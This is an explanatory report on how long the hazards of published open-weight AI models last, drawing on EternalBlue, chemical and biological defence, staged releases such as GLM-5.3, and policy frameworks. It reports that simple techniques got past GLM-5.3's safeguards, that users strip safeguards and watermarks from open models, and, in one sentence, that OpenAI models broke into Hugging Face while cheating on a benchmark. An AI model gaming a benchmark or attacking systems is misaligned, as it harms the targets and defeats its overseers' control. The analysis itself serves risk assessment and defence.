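The hacking tool EternalBlue provides a longer record of what happens when people cannot take back something dangerous but can defend against it. It let attackers take control of Windows computers over a network. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, according to Penligent's *EternalBlue CVE, Finally Explained*. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool, which came from the US National Security Agency. In May, two months after the patch, criminals used the tool to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of systems.

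WannaCry frightened many organisations into updating, and the number of vulnerable servers on the internet fell steeply, as Dark Reading's *EternalBlue Longevity Underscores Patching Problem* reports. But three years after the leak, more than 100 sources were still using EternalBlue to attack systems every day. Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* shows that WannaCry was still the most detected malware of this kind in 2019. Five years after the leak, a writer for SANS, a security training organisation, estimated that thousands of systems still had the flaw.

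Many of the remaining machines are hard to update. Panda Security's *EternalBlue Exploit* cites medical equipment that runs an old version of Windows and is expensive to replace. The people who depend on such equipment may not know that a patch exists, let alone be able to install it.

EternalBlue lasted longer than most attacks. Culafi reports that Verizon found the chance of renewed attacks on a flaw falls about 30 days after the last known attack, again after 90 days, and again after roughly nine months. After a year, the chance is about the same as for a flaw that nobody has ever exploited. Even so, many of the flaws attackers keep returning to are years old.

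An AI model can stay dangerous for longer than EternalBlue because it is not tied to one flaw. But since the model never changes, defenders can run the same weights on their own software and try to find the flaws before an attacker does. They would have to repeat the search whenever they changed the software, and still install the fixes on the old medical equipment.

### Biology and chemistry

Knowledge about biological and chemical harm goes out of date slowly. Programmers can rewrite a vulnerable program in an afternoon, but nobody has a comparable way to change how the human nervous system works. A correct account of how a poison affects the body will be about as correct in 20 years, so a model that contains such dangerous knowledge may lose very little of its value with age.

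Defence also depends on physical steps. A vaccine is the closest thing to a software patch, but scientists must develop and test it, factories must produce it, and health workers must give it to one person at a time. It usually protects against one disease or a few related ones, and immunity may fade. Against chemical agents, people need masks, protective clothing and antidotes close by during an attack. Most civilians do not have them, and few would wear a mask all day for years in case one came.

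If A and C stayed constant and defenders needed five years to halve the share of unprotected people, the hazard would still be at 57 per cent of its original level after four years. The five-year figure is invented, but a physical programme for a whole population is much more likely to take years than weeks.

Physical steps also hold attackers back, because a model can supply only advice, not materials, equipment or practical skill. Answering questions takes little computing, so cheaper chips probably raise A much less here than in hacking. Tse and colleagues count mandatory checks by DNA suppliers among the measures that make a society more resilient. Such checks work even if the buyer has an excellent model, as long as no supplier skips them.

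How much a model's advice adds is uncertain. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone, and suggested that the best places to intervene might come later in the process. Models have improved greatly since then. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, which is a weaker finding than showing that they do. But if a published model did provide such help, the hazard would probably last far longer than one from a software flaw.

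### Fraud and fake images

Kapoor and colleagues point out that existing email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. But fraudsters can move to channels with weaker filters. In the simulated attacks that Verizon analysed, fake text messages and phone calls succeeded 40 per cent more often than fake emails. The comparison does not isolate the effect of AI, but it suggests where a convincing cloned voice would be most useful.

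Labels help less with open-weight models than with closed ones. The provider of a closed image generator can put an invisible watermark in every picture. People who run an open-weight generator themselves can leave the watermark out or, as Tse and colleagues note, remove a labelling method that the developer built into the weights. Detectors then have to recognise a fake from its content alone.

Detectors should get better over time at catching the output of a generator that never changes, because their developers can collect that output and learn its typical errors. But users fine-tune generators and edit the results, and newer generators make different errors. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-made scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. Without such data, it is hard to tell whether detection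 is keeping up.

Perfect detection would not solve the problem of fake intimate images, because a picture can humiliate the person it appears to show even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Before the current generators existed, a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. According to Kapoor and colleagues, open-weight models made this worse because people can fine-tune them to depict a particular person and then share the fine-tuned model with others who have no technical skill.

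They conclude that keeping general image generators out of circulation is no longer feasible. Hosts can still remove models built specifically for this abuse, and social media companies can take down the images, but small or encrypted services may do neither. Better safeguards on future models will not help, because people can keep misusing the ones already released. The generators are cheap to run and already good enough for this abuse, and the people they harm can do little to protect themselves. Nothing in this case reduces the hazard the way patching does for a software flaw.

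### Marginal risk

These differences concern the total hazard from a capability. A developer deciding whether to publish a particular model usually looks only at its marginal risk, the part the release adds. Kapoor and colleagues set out a method for assessing it. The analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model, looks for evidence of what the model adds, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining assumptions. They applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

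They also tried it on two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for fake intimate images but low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. At the time, they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Both assumptions need rechecking after the attacks and experiments of 2026, so the low rating should not be applied to current models.

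More recent evidence suggests that AI mostly helps attackers do familiar things. For Verizon's report, Anthropic supplied data on 793 malicious users it had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. Munera reports that the median technique they asked about already appeared in 55 known pieces of malware. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. The data covers only people Anthropic caught, all of them using a closed model. It is also better evidence about novelty than about scale. Breaking into 11 organisations in 26 seconds might be new, even though breaking into a school through a known flaw is not.

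A newer release can reduce an older model's marginal risk to zero. Suppose that criminals use model X to cause 10 units of harm a month. Another developer then publishes model Y, which is equally capable, equally cheap and available to the same people. If every copy of either model vanished, the criminals would use the other and the harm would stay at 10. Each model therefore has a marginal risk of zero, even though the criminals still cause 10 units of harm a month.

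The older model loses its marginal risk only if the newer one can replace it for everyone who misuses it. A model that needs 18 expensive chips does not replace one that runs on a laptop. If the newer model is closed, its developer can restrict it later, and the older model would then add risk again.

Marginal risk is a poor guide to how long people have to stay protected, because it can fall to zero the day a competitor publishes a similar model, even though nobody's exposure has changed.

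### Small increases that add up

Judging every release by the risk it adds can also let the total risk grow, as Tse and colleagues warn. Suppose developers publish any model that raises the existing risk by no more than 5 per cent. If each release adds the full 5 per cent, the risk more than doubles after 15 releases and more than quadruples after 30. Every release passes, because each is compared with a baseline that includes all the earlier ones.

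Withholding a model sometimes deprives the public of its benefits without making anyone safer, because somebody else would publish a similar model anyway. But if every developer publishes for this reason, together they cause the releases that each assumed were inevitable. And a developer who publishes because it wrongly expects others to do so cannot take the weights back.

How significant a release looks also depends on what it is compared with. Moonshot defended the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro by comparing it with closed models that had been public for at least three months. The comparison is relevant because attackers had access to those models, but the developers of closed models can still restrict or withdraw them. Treating closed models as permanent therefore understates the significance of an open release.

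One remedy is to measure the accumulated increase from a fixed date as well as the increase from each release. With a limit of 50 per cent above the starting level, the ninth release in the example would fail, even though it adds only 5 per cent. Tse and colleagues recommend a less strict periodic review of whether the overall trend in capabilities calls for a different threshold. A fixed limit could become too strict if defences improved, because it would block models that no longer posed much danger. Whoever sets the limit would have to keep measuring V, which is feasible for software patches but much harder for fraud or biological attacks.

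## Which controls work before and after release

Before a model's weights are public, the developer can test the model, change it, restrict who uses it or decide not to publish. Once the weights are public, nobody can enforce a limit on releases, and most of the protection has to come from other people, such as the companies that host models, the programmers who patch software and the suppliers who check customers' orders.

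### Testing for the worst case

Many leading AI companies have adopted frontier safety policies, which commit them to safeguards if a model's abilities pass a set level. According to Zhang, nearly all the published policies set such levels for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Safeguards such as identity checks and monitoring work only while the developer controls access to the model, so a developer who plans to publish the weights has to know what the model could do without those safeguards.

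Tse and colleagues therefore treat worst-case testing, like OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, as a necessary step before publication. They also cite evidence that the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size, so finding little risk in a small model doesn't show that a larger one is safe.

The result also depends on which attacker the testers assume. Zhang finds that developers often leave this vague, and proposes that they describe the attacker in advance by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Time is especially important for open weights, because a test that gives the attacker two weeks does not cover someone who can keep the file for five years and try each new technique on it.

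Even careful tests give limited assurance. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4.6 is a closed model, so Anthropic could still restrict it if the worry proved justified.

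### Lower thresholds and three zones

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 asks developers to weigh four dimensions of risk, each of which changes when the weights become public:

| Dimension | What it covers | What publication changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what rules and oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, unobserved |
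| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, from criminals to honest mistakes | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model makes possible without safeguards | Fine-tuning can bring out more than the released model shows |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand harm and recover | Defenders get the model too |

A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the capability together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues intend this as an overall judgement and give no formula, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same model.

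Tse and colleagues conclude that the threshold should be lower for open weights. Suppose a developer accepts 10 units of expected harm a month. If the safeguards on a closed model stop 95 per cent of misuse, the developer can offer a model that would cause 200 units without them. If the developer publishes the weights and expects people to strip the safeguards, the limit falls to a model that would cause 10. The difference is smaller when the closed model's safeguards are weak. If they stop only half of the misuse, the closed limit is 20 units. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people have also misused closed models, in some cases through fine-tuning services that the developers sell.

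The framework sorts models into three zones. Green-zone models pose a broadly acceptable risk even if someone modifies them maliciously, so the developer can publish them. Yellow-zone models pose a risk that is tolerable only with extra measures, such as gradual release, access for vetted researchers, or use through the developer's own service. Red-zone models have crossed a threshold for a specific danger, such as biological threats, and the developer suspends their release.

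The yellow zone suits open-weight models poorly because most of its measures stop working once the weights are published. A developer can keep a model in that zone for months, but must eventually either judge it safe enough for the green zone or keep the weights private.

Tse and colleagues also base the amount of scrutiny on how a release compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them requires the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified checks. This saves effort, but it judges danger against a baseline that rises as closed models improve. A model well below the best closed ones in 2028 may be far more capable than anything available in 2026, and defences may not have improved as quickly.

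### GLM-5.3's staged release

Z.AI's handling of GLM-5.3 is the framework's own example of staged release. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news item, reports Z.AI's explanation that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that the company wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, other users then got access through Z.AI's service, and the weights followed on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.AI used the two weeks for additional safety tests. Interconnects' index dates the release of the weights to 4 September, a week later than the news reports.

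The scores in the model card explain the caution. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, it scored 84.5, slightly above the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though according to KIberblick it was still behind both at exploiting the flaws it found.

The security partners found 2,436 verified flaws, more than 1,000 of them medium to high risk, in 269 software projects including Android, Windows and macOS, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). (Zhipu is Z.AI's name in China.) The article appeared on 16 August, so the partners had these results at least 12 days before the public had the weights.

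Twelve days is a short time for patching. At the rate organisations dealt with known flaws in the Qualys data, more than half of cases would still be open after two weeks, even if every software company had a fix ready on the first day.

The extra fortnight also did little to strengthen the model's own safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI. Even strong refusals might not have survived fine-tuning. The main benefit of the staged release was probably that partners could start looking for flaws early.

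Z.AI helped write the framework, which came out after GLM-5.3's release and describes that release favourably. GLM-5.3 is therefore an example of staged release, but not an independent test of whether the approach works.

### How far open models are behind

Defenders often get another head start that no developer planned. The strongest models have usually been closed, so people can see what a closed model does before an open-weight model can do the same. This delay, the open-weight lag, gives defenders a response window in which they can still prevent some of the harm.

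*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since Kimi's release.

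The 64-day figure is more useful to defenders because it measures how long the ability existed in closed models before anyone could download it. The 93-day figure measures how out of date the best open-weight model was in early December. At release, the lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 71 for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. A defender who planned for the five-model average of 107 days would have been six weeks late for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

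Hacking needs a separate estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and a model from just under seven months earlier on simulated networks. One of these networks requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours.

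AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because AISI tested few networks and could not tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or for lack of planning. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

In October 2026, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), describes this as the gap between the best open-weight model "today" and older closed ones. If the gap is counted back from October, GLM-5.3 was only about five months behind when its weights were released.

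| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on an index of general ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

These figures are compatible because they cover different models and skills and are measured from different dates. The longer estimate in October therefore does not show that open-weight models had fallen further behind since July. AISI later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and concluded that the gap in hacking was roughly unchanged.

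The longer-term trend is less clear. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that open-weight models lagged by 5 to 22 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI found an average of four months for models from early 2026. The lag seems to have shrunk a lot and then stayed at a few months, although Epoch AI changed its methods between estimates.

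All these estimates start from models the public could use. Companies may have had equally capable private models earlier, but outside defenders can't prepare with a model they know nothing about.

The capability may also be cheaper when it arrives in open-weight form. At the developers' listed prices, a long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the older closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, so the costs aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A well-funded group can therefore use the capability sooner than somebody with a gaming computer.

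### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available for preparation an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee that a dangerous capability will spread and ends when the capability becomes widely available, so it can be longer than the open-weight lag. Suppose tests in January show that closed models will probably acquire a skill by June. If they acquire it in June and open-weight models match them in October, the lag is four months and the buffer is nine months.

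Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or by forecasting capabilities earlier. Toner argues that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because companies' tests suggested that their models were close to doing so. The buffer can disappear without warning if somebody invents a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

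Much of the preparation needs no AI. Toner suggests training the operators of power grids and other critical systems, planning for recovery after large attacks, monitoring disease and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged governments to take such measures as well as trying to control the spread of AI, which becomes harder as more developers build advanced models.

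How much a buffer helps depends on how quickly each defence works. The patching rate in the Qualys data implies that about 14 per cent of cases would still be open 64 days after CISA listed a flaw, and a little over 9 per cent after six months. Extra months soon stop helping with known flaws, because nobody patches most of the systems still exposed. The extra time is more useful for finding unknown flaws.

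If biological defences take five years to protect half of a population, a six-month buffer would leave time to protect just under 7 per cent of it.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by restricting Claude Mythos Preview to a selected group of them, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic regarded the model as the first AI able to build sophisticated attacks independently from start to finish. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The weights of GLM-5.3 came out less than five months after the programme began, and Fasano and colleagues present that model as having similar abilities without meaningful safeguards.

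Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, supports only part of Anthropic's case for caution. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic therefore had good reason to restrict Mythos. But the figure of 10,000 is for flaws found, and defenders with other good models might have found many of the same ones.

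The figure also doesn't measure how much safer users became. A flaw stays open until programmers write a fix and users install it, and a published fix can help attackers, as Ament and colleagues showed with Firefox. A better measure would be the share of the 10,000 flaws that users had closed by 28 August, when the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. The wave of disclosures in October suggests that much of the work remained. Lambert expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

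Still, a fix that users installed in June protected them in September, whichever model an attacker had. Glasswing could also help organisations that never had access to Mythos, if they installed the resulting patches.

### Controls that still work after release

Once the weights are public, Tse and colleagues would have hosting platforms check who their customers are and watch for misuse. Casper and colleagues note that sites that store models, such as Hugging Face, already struggle to identify and remove models that break their content policies. There are too many models to examine by hand, and testing how each behaves after fine-tuning takes a lot of compute.

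Companies that host models for paying customers may have more influence. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick, so many people will rent access from a host, which can ask for identification, keep records and block accounts. IT之家 reports that the licence requires organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before they offer the model as a service. But smaller hosts need no review, and a criminal would probably choose one that makes few checks. Attackers with their own hardware can run the model without a host.

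Incident reports have to cover what the developer cannot see. Tse and colleagues suggest studying the misuse of comparable closed models, watching public derivatives and sharing early warnings. Most reports will have to come from victims and from investigators such as GreyNoise. Other organisations can use these reports to decide which flaw to fix first, even though reporting cannot recall the model.

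Patching works no matter how many copies of the model exist, because it changes the target instead of the model. The Firefox experiment suggests that software companies should also shorten the time between making a fix public and delivering it to users.

Checks on DNA orders also work whichever AI model the customer used, but they can lose their legal backing. Toner cites the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI as an example. Özcan and colleagues recount that President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

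Two of the main steps in chemical defence, avoiding the hazard and wearing protection, have fairly close counterparts in defence against released AI capabilities. A hospital can avoid the hazard by disconnecting an old scanner from the internet, or protect the scanner by installing a patch. Both measures have drawbacks, as a protective suit does, because the scanner may be less useful offline and the patch may cause an outage.

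Clean-up has no equivalent that reaches private copies, even for a published model that turns out to belong in the red zone.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, to show that they comply. Özcan and colleagues stress that the Code is voluntary, but the Act is binding.

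Tse and colleagues list four requirements for open-weight models with "systemic risk", meaning highly capable models that could cause large-scale harm. Developers must evaluate the model, test it by attacking it, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections. Because monitoring is difficult after release, the Code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before publication, clear documentation, and warnings to the people who will build on the model.

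The duty to report incidents has limited effect for open weights because a developer can report only the incidents it hears about. Protecting the weights from theft matters mainly before release.

Somebody who changes a published model can become its legal provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A hospital that trains a model to take notes would probably not meet that test. A person who restored a dangerous capability might, but regulators would first have to find that person. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

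Zhang notes that California's SB 53 law requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risks. In China, a national standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, warn users of risks and specify forbidden uses.

### The dispute over publication

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, want developers to publish a model only with credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks. They propose several tiers of access, with more openness for models that prove safer. They point out that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, because the industry has no common standard.

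Credible evidence is hard to define. If tests can reveal danger but never prove safety, a strict definition would keep every highly capable model closed, while a loose one would let a developer publish after tests that failed to find a problem. Zhang's proposal to describe the attacker in advance helps, because a developer could then at least say which attackers the evidence covers.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) is more favourable to publication and relies on marginal risk and staged access. This approach works better against hacking than against fake intimate images, because delaying release does little for the victims of those images.

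Supporters of open models also argue that publication equips defenders. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against intruders is a good example, because the closed models had refused to help. Z.AI's partners found thousands of flaws while the weights were still private, so their findings support early access for defenders more than publication. Publication extends access to people whom no developer would have vetted, such as a small security team abroad or an organisation that cannot send its data to an outside company.

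Zhang doubts that this is enough, because defenders have to guard against every kind of attack and an attacker needs to succeed only once. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts tended to expect attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term. But defenders benefit from scale, since one fix can protect everyone who installs the update.

Others question whether restricting access can work at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping dangerous AI from spreading by tracking advanced chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. Toner replies that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly, so controls would have to cover more and more people. Toner compares this to nuclear weapons needing less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do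 AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear controls were extremely costly even though they could target a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium.

By June 2026, the security newsletter Risky Business said in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the attempt to limit hacking ability to trustworthy users had already failed. It was commenting on a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that organisations must prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

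Delaying release can still be useful. Toner, who opposes permanent restrictions, still favours holding back open versions of new capabilities for a while. A few months' delay can help against hacking but would achieve little against biological weapons, so a much stricter threshold is reasonable for models that could help with them. But if the cost of building such a model keeps falling, withholding it only delays the spread of its capabilities, and governments would need to use that time to work on vaccines, stockpiles and DNA checks.

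## Where the comparison with evaporation fails, and what might replace it

Copies of a published model don't evaporate, but that is only one way the model differs from a chemical on the ground. People can leave contaminated ground. The chemical harms people whether or not anyone intends it to, instruments can show when the ground is clean, and nobody loses anything useful when the chemical is gone. Military advice on persistence depends on all of this, so each point needs checking before anyone applies the advice to AI.

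### A place that people can leave

A chemical release has a boundary that can be drawn on a map, so people can know how far away to stay. For a large chlorine spill, a sample table from the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommends keeping everyone at least 480 metres away and protecting people up to 2.4 kilometres downwind by day. At night the downwind distance rises to 7.4 kilometres, because cooler air and lighter winds let the vapour travel further before it thins. These are worst-case figures.

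A published model has no such boundary. A criminal in one country can run the model on chips rented in another and attack a school in a third, so people can't protect themselves by staying away from the criminal's computer.

One could defend the comparison by saying that the danger zone surrounds the targets, wherever the weights are, so a hospital that takes a machine offline has moved it out of danger. Governments can also act in particular places. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

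This defence works for computers whose owners can find and disconnect them. It doesn't protect a woman whose photographs are already online, since someone can fake an intimate image of her wherever she lives. It also doesn't protect a population exposed to a new disease, because people can't move somewhere safe as a town's residents can after a chlorine spill.

### Harm that needs a user

Nerve agent on a door handle injures whoever touches it, but model weights on a disk do nothing until somebody runs them. Scott Alexander makes this point in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), where he argues that the weights cannot commit terrorism, though a terrorist could use them for advice. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, likewise attributes the harm to people who use a model maliciously.

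With enough users, however, individual intentions matter less. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people hold a model and each has a 1 in 200,000 chance in any month of trying to cause serious harm with it. An average of five people would try each month, and the chance of a month without any attempt would be below 1 per cent. A planner can then estimate how often people will attempt misuse without knowing who they will be.

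AI agents can also cause harm that nobody asked for. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nobody had told them to attack the company, although someone had started them and was paying for their computing.

The comparison is still useful for forecasting how much misuse to expect. It fails as a guide to what would end the danger, because criminals, unlike mustard agent, respond to the threat of prison. If police caught more of the people who misuse models, the 1 in 200,000 figure would probably fall. Attackers also choose when to act, so a year without attacks is weaker evidence of safety than a year of clean soil samples.

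### Showing that the danger has gone

The Joint Chiefs describe four levels of confidence in identifying a chemical, biological or radioactive hazard, from a quick field test to analysis by a nationally recognised laboratory. Commanders can ask for more tests until they are sure enough to make a decision. No amount of testing could give similar confidence that nobody holds a copy of a model, because it would have to cover every disk in the world. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, contrast this with nuclear technology, where large movements of reactors, fuel and centrifuges across borders are relatively easy to notice.

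Detection can be poor in military defence too. The Joint Chiefs warn that biological detectors miss some agents and raise false alarms, and that people may sometimes be the only detector. Doctors may first learn of an attack when patients arrive with an unusual illness. Similarly, investigators often learn of AI misuse from its victims. But doctors can eventually see new cases stop, whereas people who hold a model can resume attacks with it at any time.

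Some researchers hope to inspect hardware instead. Hatz describes work by Baker, who thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty could be manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips. Hatz also cites Sastry and colleagues, who caution that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of trained weights could undermine controls on hardware. Inspectors who counted chips might find a large computing centre but would miss a copy of the weights on somebody's hard disk.

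Testing the targets is more promising. An organisation can run the published weights against its own systems to see whether the attacks still work, which is the closest AI equivalent to sampling a cleaned building. This covers only the attacks that the testers try, and it has no safe counterpart for biological weapons, but a company can learn something useful about its own exposure even while thousands of copies of the weights remain in circulation.

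### Benefits from the same release

Nobody benefits from nerve agent on a road, whereas a single model can serve an attacker, a hospital and a company's security team on the same day. Klyman and Piliero observe that nuclear inspectors can watch for bomb-grade fuel because power stations can run without it. An AI system has no separate peaceful "mode", so one that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

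Many dangerous chemicals also have ordinary uses. The Joint Chiefs' guidance covers toxic industrial chemicals, including chlorine and ammonia, that soldiers may encounter near factories and storage sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes account of a toxic chemical's intended use, so a country can keep chlorine for treating water.

That makes the comparison hold for chemicals in a tank, but not for chemicals that have escaped. Chlorine is useful under controlled conditions and becomes dangerous when it leaks, whereas the same copies of a published model bring both the benefits and the danger.

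Defending against a released model can be better for the public than having every copy disappear. Suppose a model does 30 units of good and 10 units of harm a month. If every copy vanished, the public would lose a net benefit of 20 units a month. A defence that halved the harm and left the copies alone would raise that net benefit to 25. A long-lasting release is therefore not automatically bad, although these totals leave out an important problem, since the people who benefit may not be the ones who are harmed.

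### A sealed stock of agent

The perfume bottle in Amesbury suggests comparing a model to a sealed stock of agent, which stays dangerous until somebody finds and destroys it. This comparison separates how long the stock exists from how long each release hurts people. A model might sit idle for three years and then be used in an attack that lasts one night.

This comparison fails because attacks don't use up a model's weights, which remain complete even after a thousand of them. A chemical container can be emptied. The Joint Chiefs' worst case for a damaged one is that everything in it escapes at once, which may be terrible but leaves nothing to escape later.

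Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have to declare their stocks and destroy them under international inspection, which reduces the world's supply. But a government that declared and deleted its copy of a published model would barely reduce the hazard, because others would still have copies.

### A contagious disease

Pathogens multiply, as copies of a model do, so how long a pathogen survives outside the body does not determine how long an outbreak lasts. The Joint Chiefs nevertheless tie a biological agent's persistence to its viability. Their tables rate pneumonic plague as unstable in the environment but highly contagious, and anthrax spores as very stable but unable to spread between people. A plague outbreak can therefore continue long after the bacteria on any particular surface have died. Similarly, the lifetime of one download page is a poor guide to how long a model will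 circulate.

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. When R is below 1, an outbreak dies out. If 1,000 people have a disease and R is 0.8, they infect 800 others, who infect 640, and so on. There are about 107 new cases in the tenth round and fewer than one in the thirty-first. Altogether, about 5,000 people catch the disease.

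If 1,000 people download a model and each new holder passes it to 0.8 others on average (R = 0.8), the copying eventually stops, after about 5,000 people have received a copy. In a disease outbreak, infected people recover or die, but the 5,000 copies of the model remain. Bringing R below 1 therefore limits how many copies are made but doesn't remove existing ones.

The medical side of the comparison works better, because vaccines do much the same job as patches. Vaccination can also protect unvaccinated people, because the disease has fewer routes to reach them. Patching gives unpatched computers less protection, because an attacker can search for them. Quarantine has no real counterpart, because a person who holds dangerous weights has no symptoms and may not want to cooperate.

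### A published exploit

An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a particular software flaw. After someone publishes one, the danger falls as people install the fix, though some machines often stay unpatched long afterward, as happened with EternalBlue. The danger from individual attacks that a model devises should decline in the same way.

A released model can remain hazardous after the flaws it has found are fixed, because it can go on to find others. Suppose attackers use it to find three new flaws a month, and each stays open for two months on average. About six flaws will then be open at any time. If defenders fix flaws twice as fast, the number falls to three, but it stays there as long as attackers keep finding flaws at the same rate. The hazard would end if the model ran out of flaws it could find, but programmers keep writing new code, which may contain more.

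Security researchers often publish the flaws they find because disclosure has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers. Matthijs Maas, who surveys 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, warns against assuming the same about AI research. Some AI capabilities exploit weaknesses in society, such as people's trust in a familiar voice, and these weaknesses may be much harder to patch than software, perhaps impossible. Maas is also wary of treating AI as an open science whose findings researchers should share whatever the risk.

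### Published scientific knowledge

Nobody can take back a scientific result once others have read it, so this comparison implies that the hazard lasts indefinitely. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that people can copy technical knowledge without limit, while nuclear technology depends on scarce materials. Attempts at secrecy have a mixed record. Hatz recounts that before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to withhold research on nuclear fission, with limited or ambiguous success. Soviet spies later got past security at the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb.

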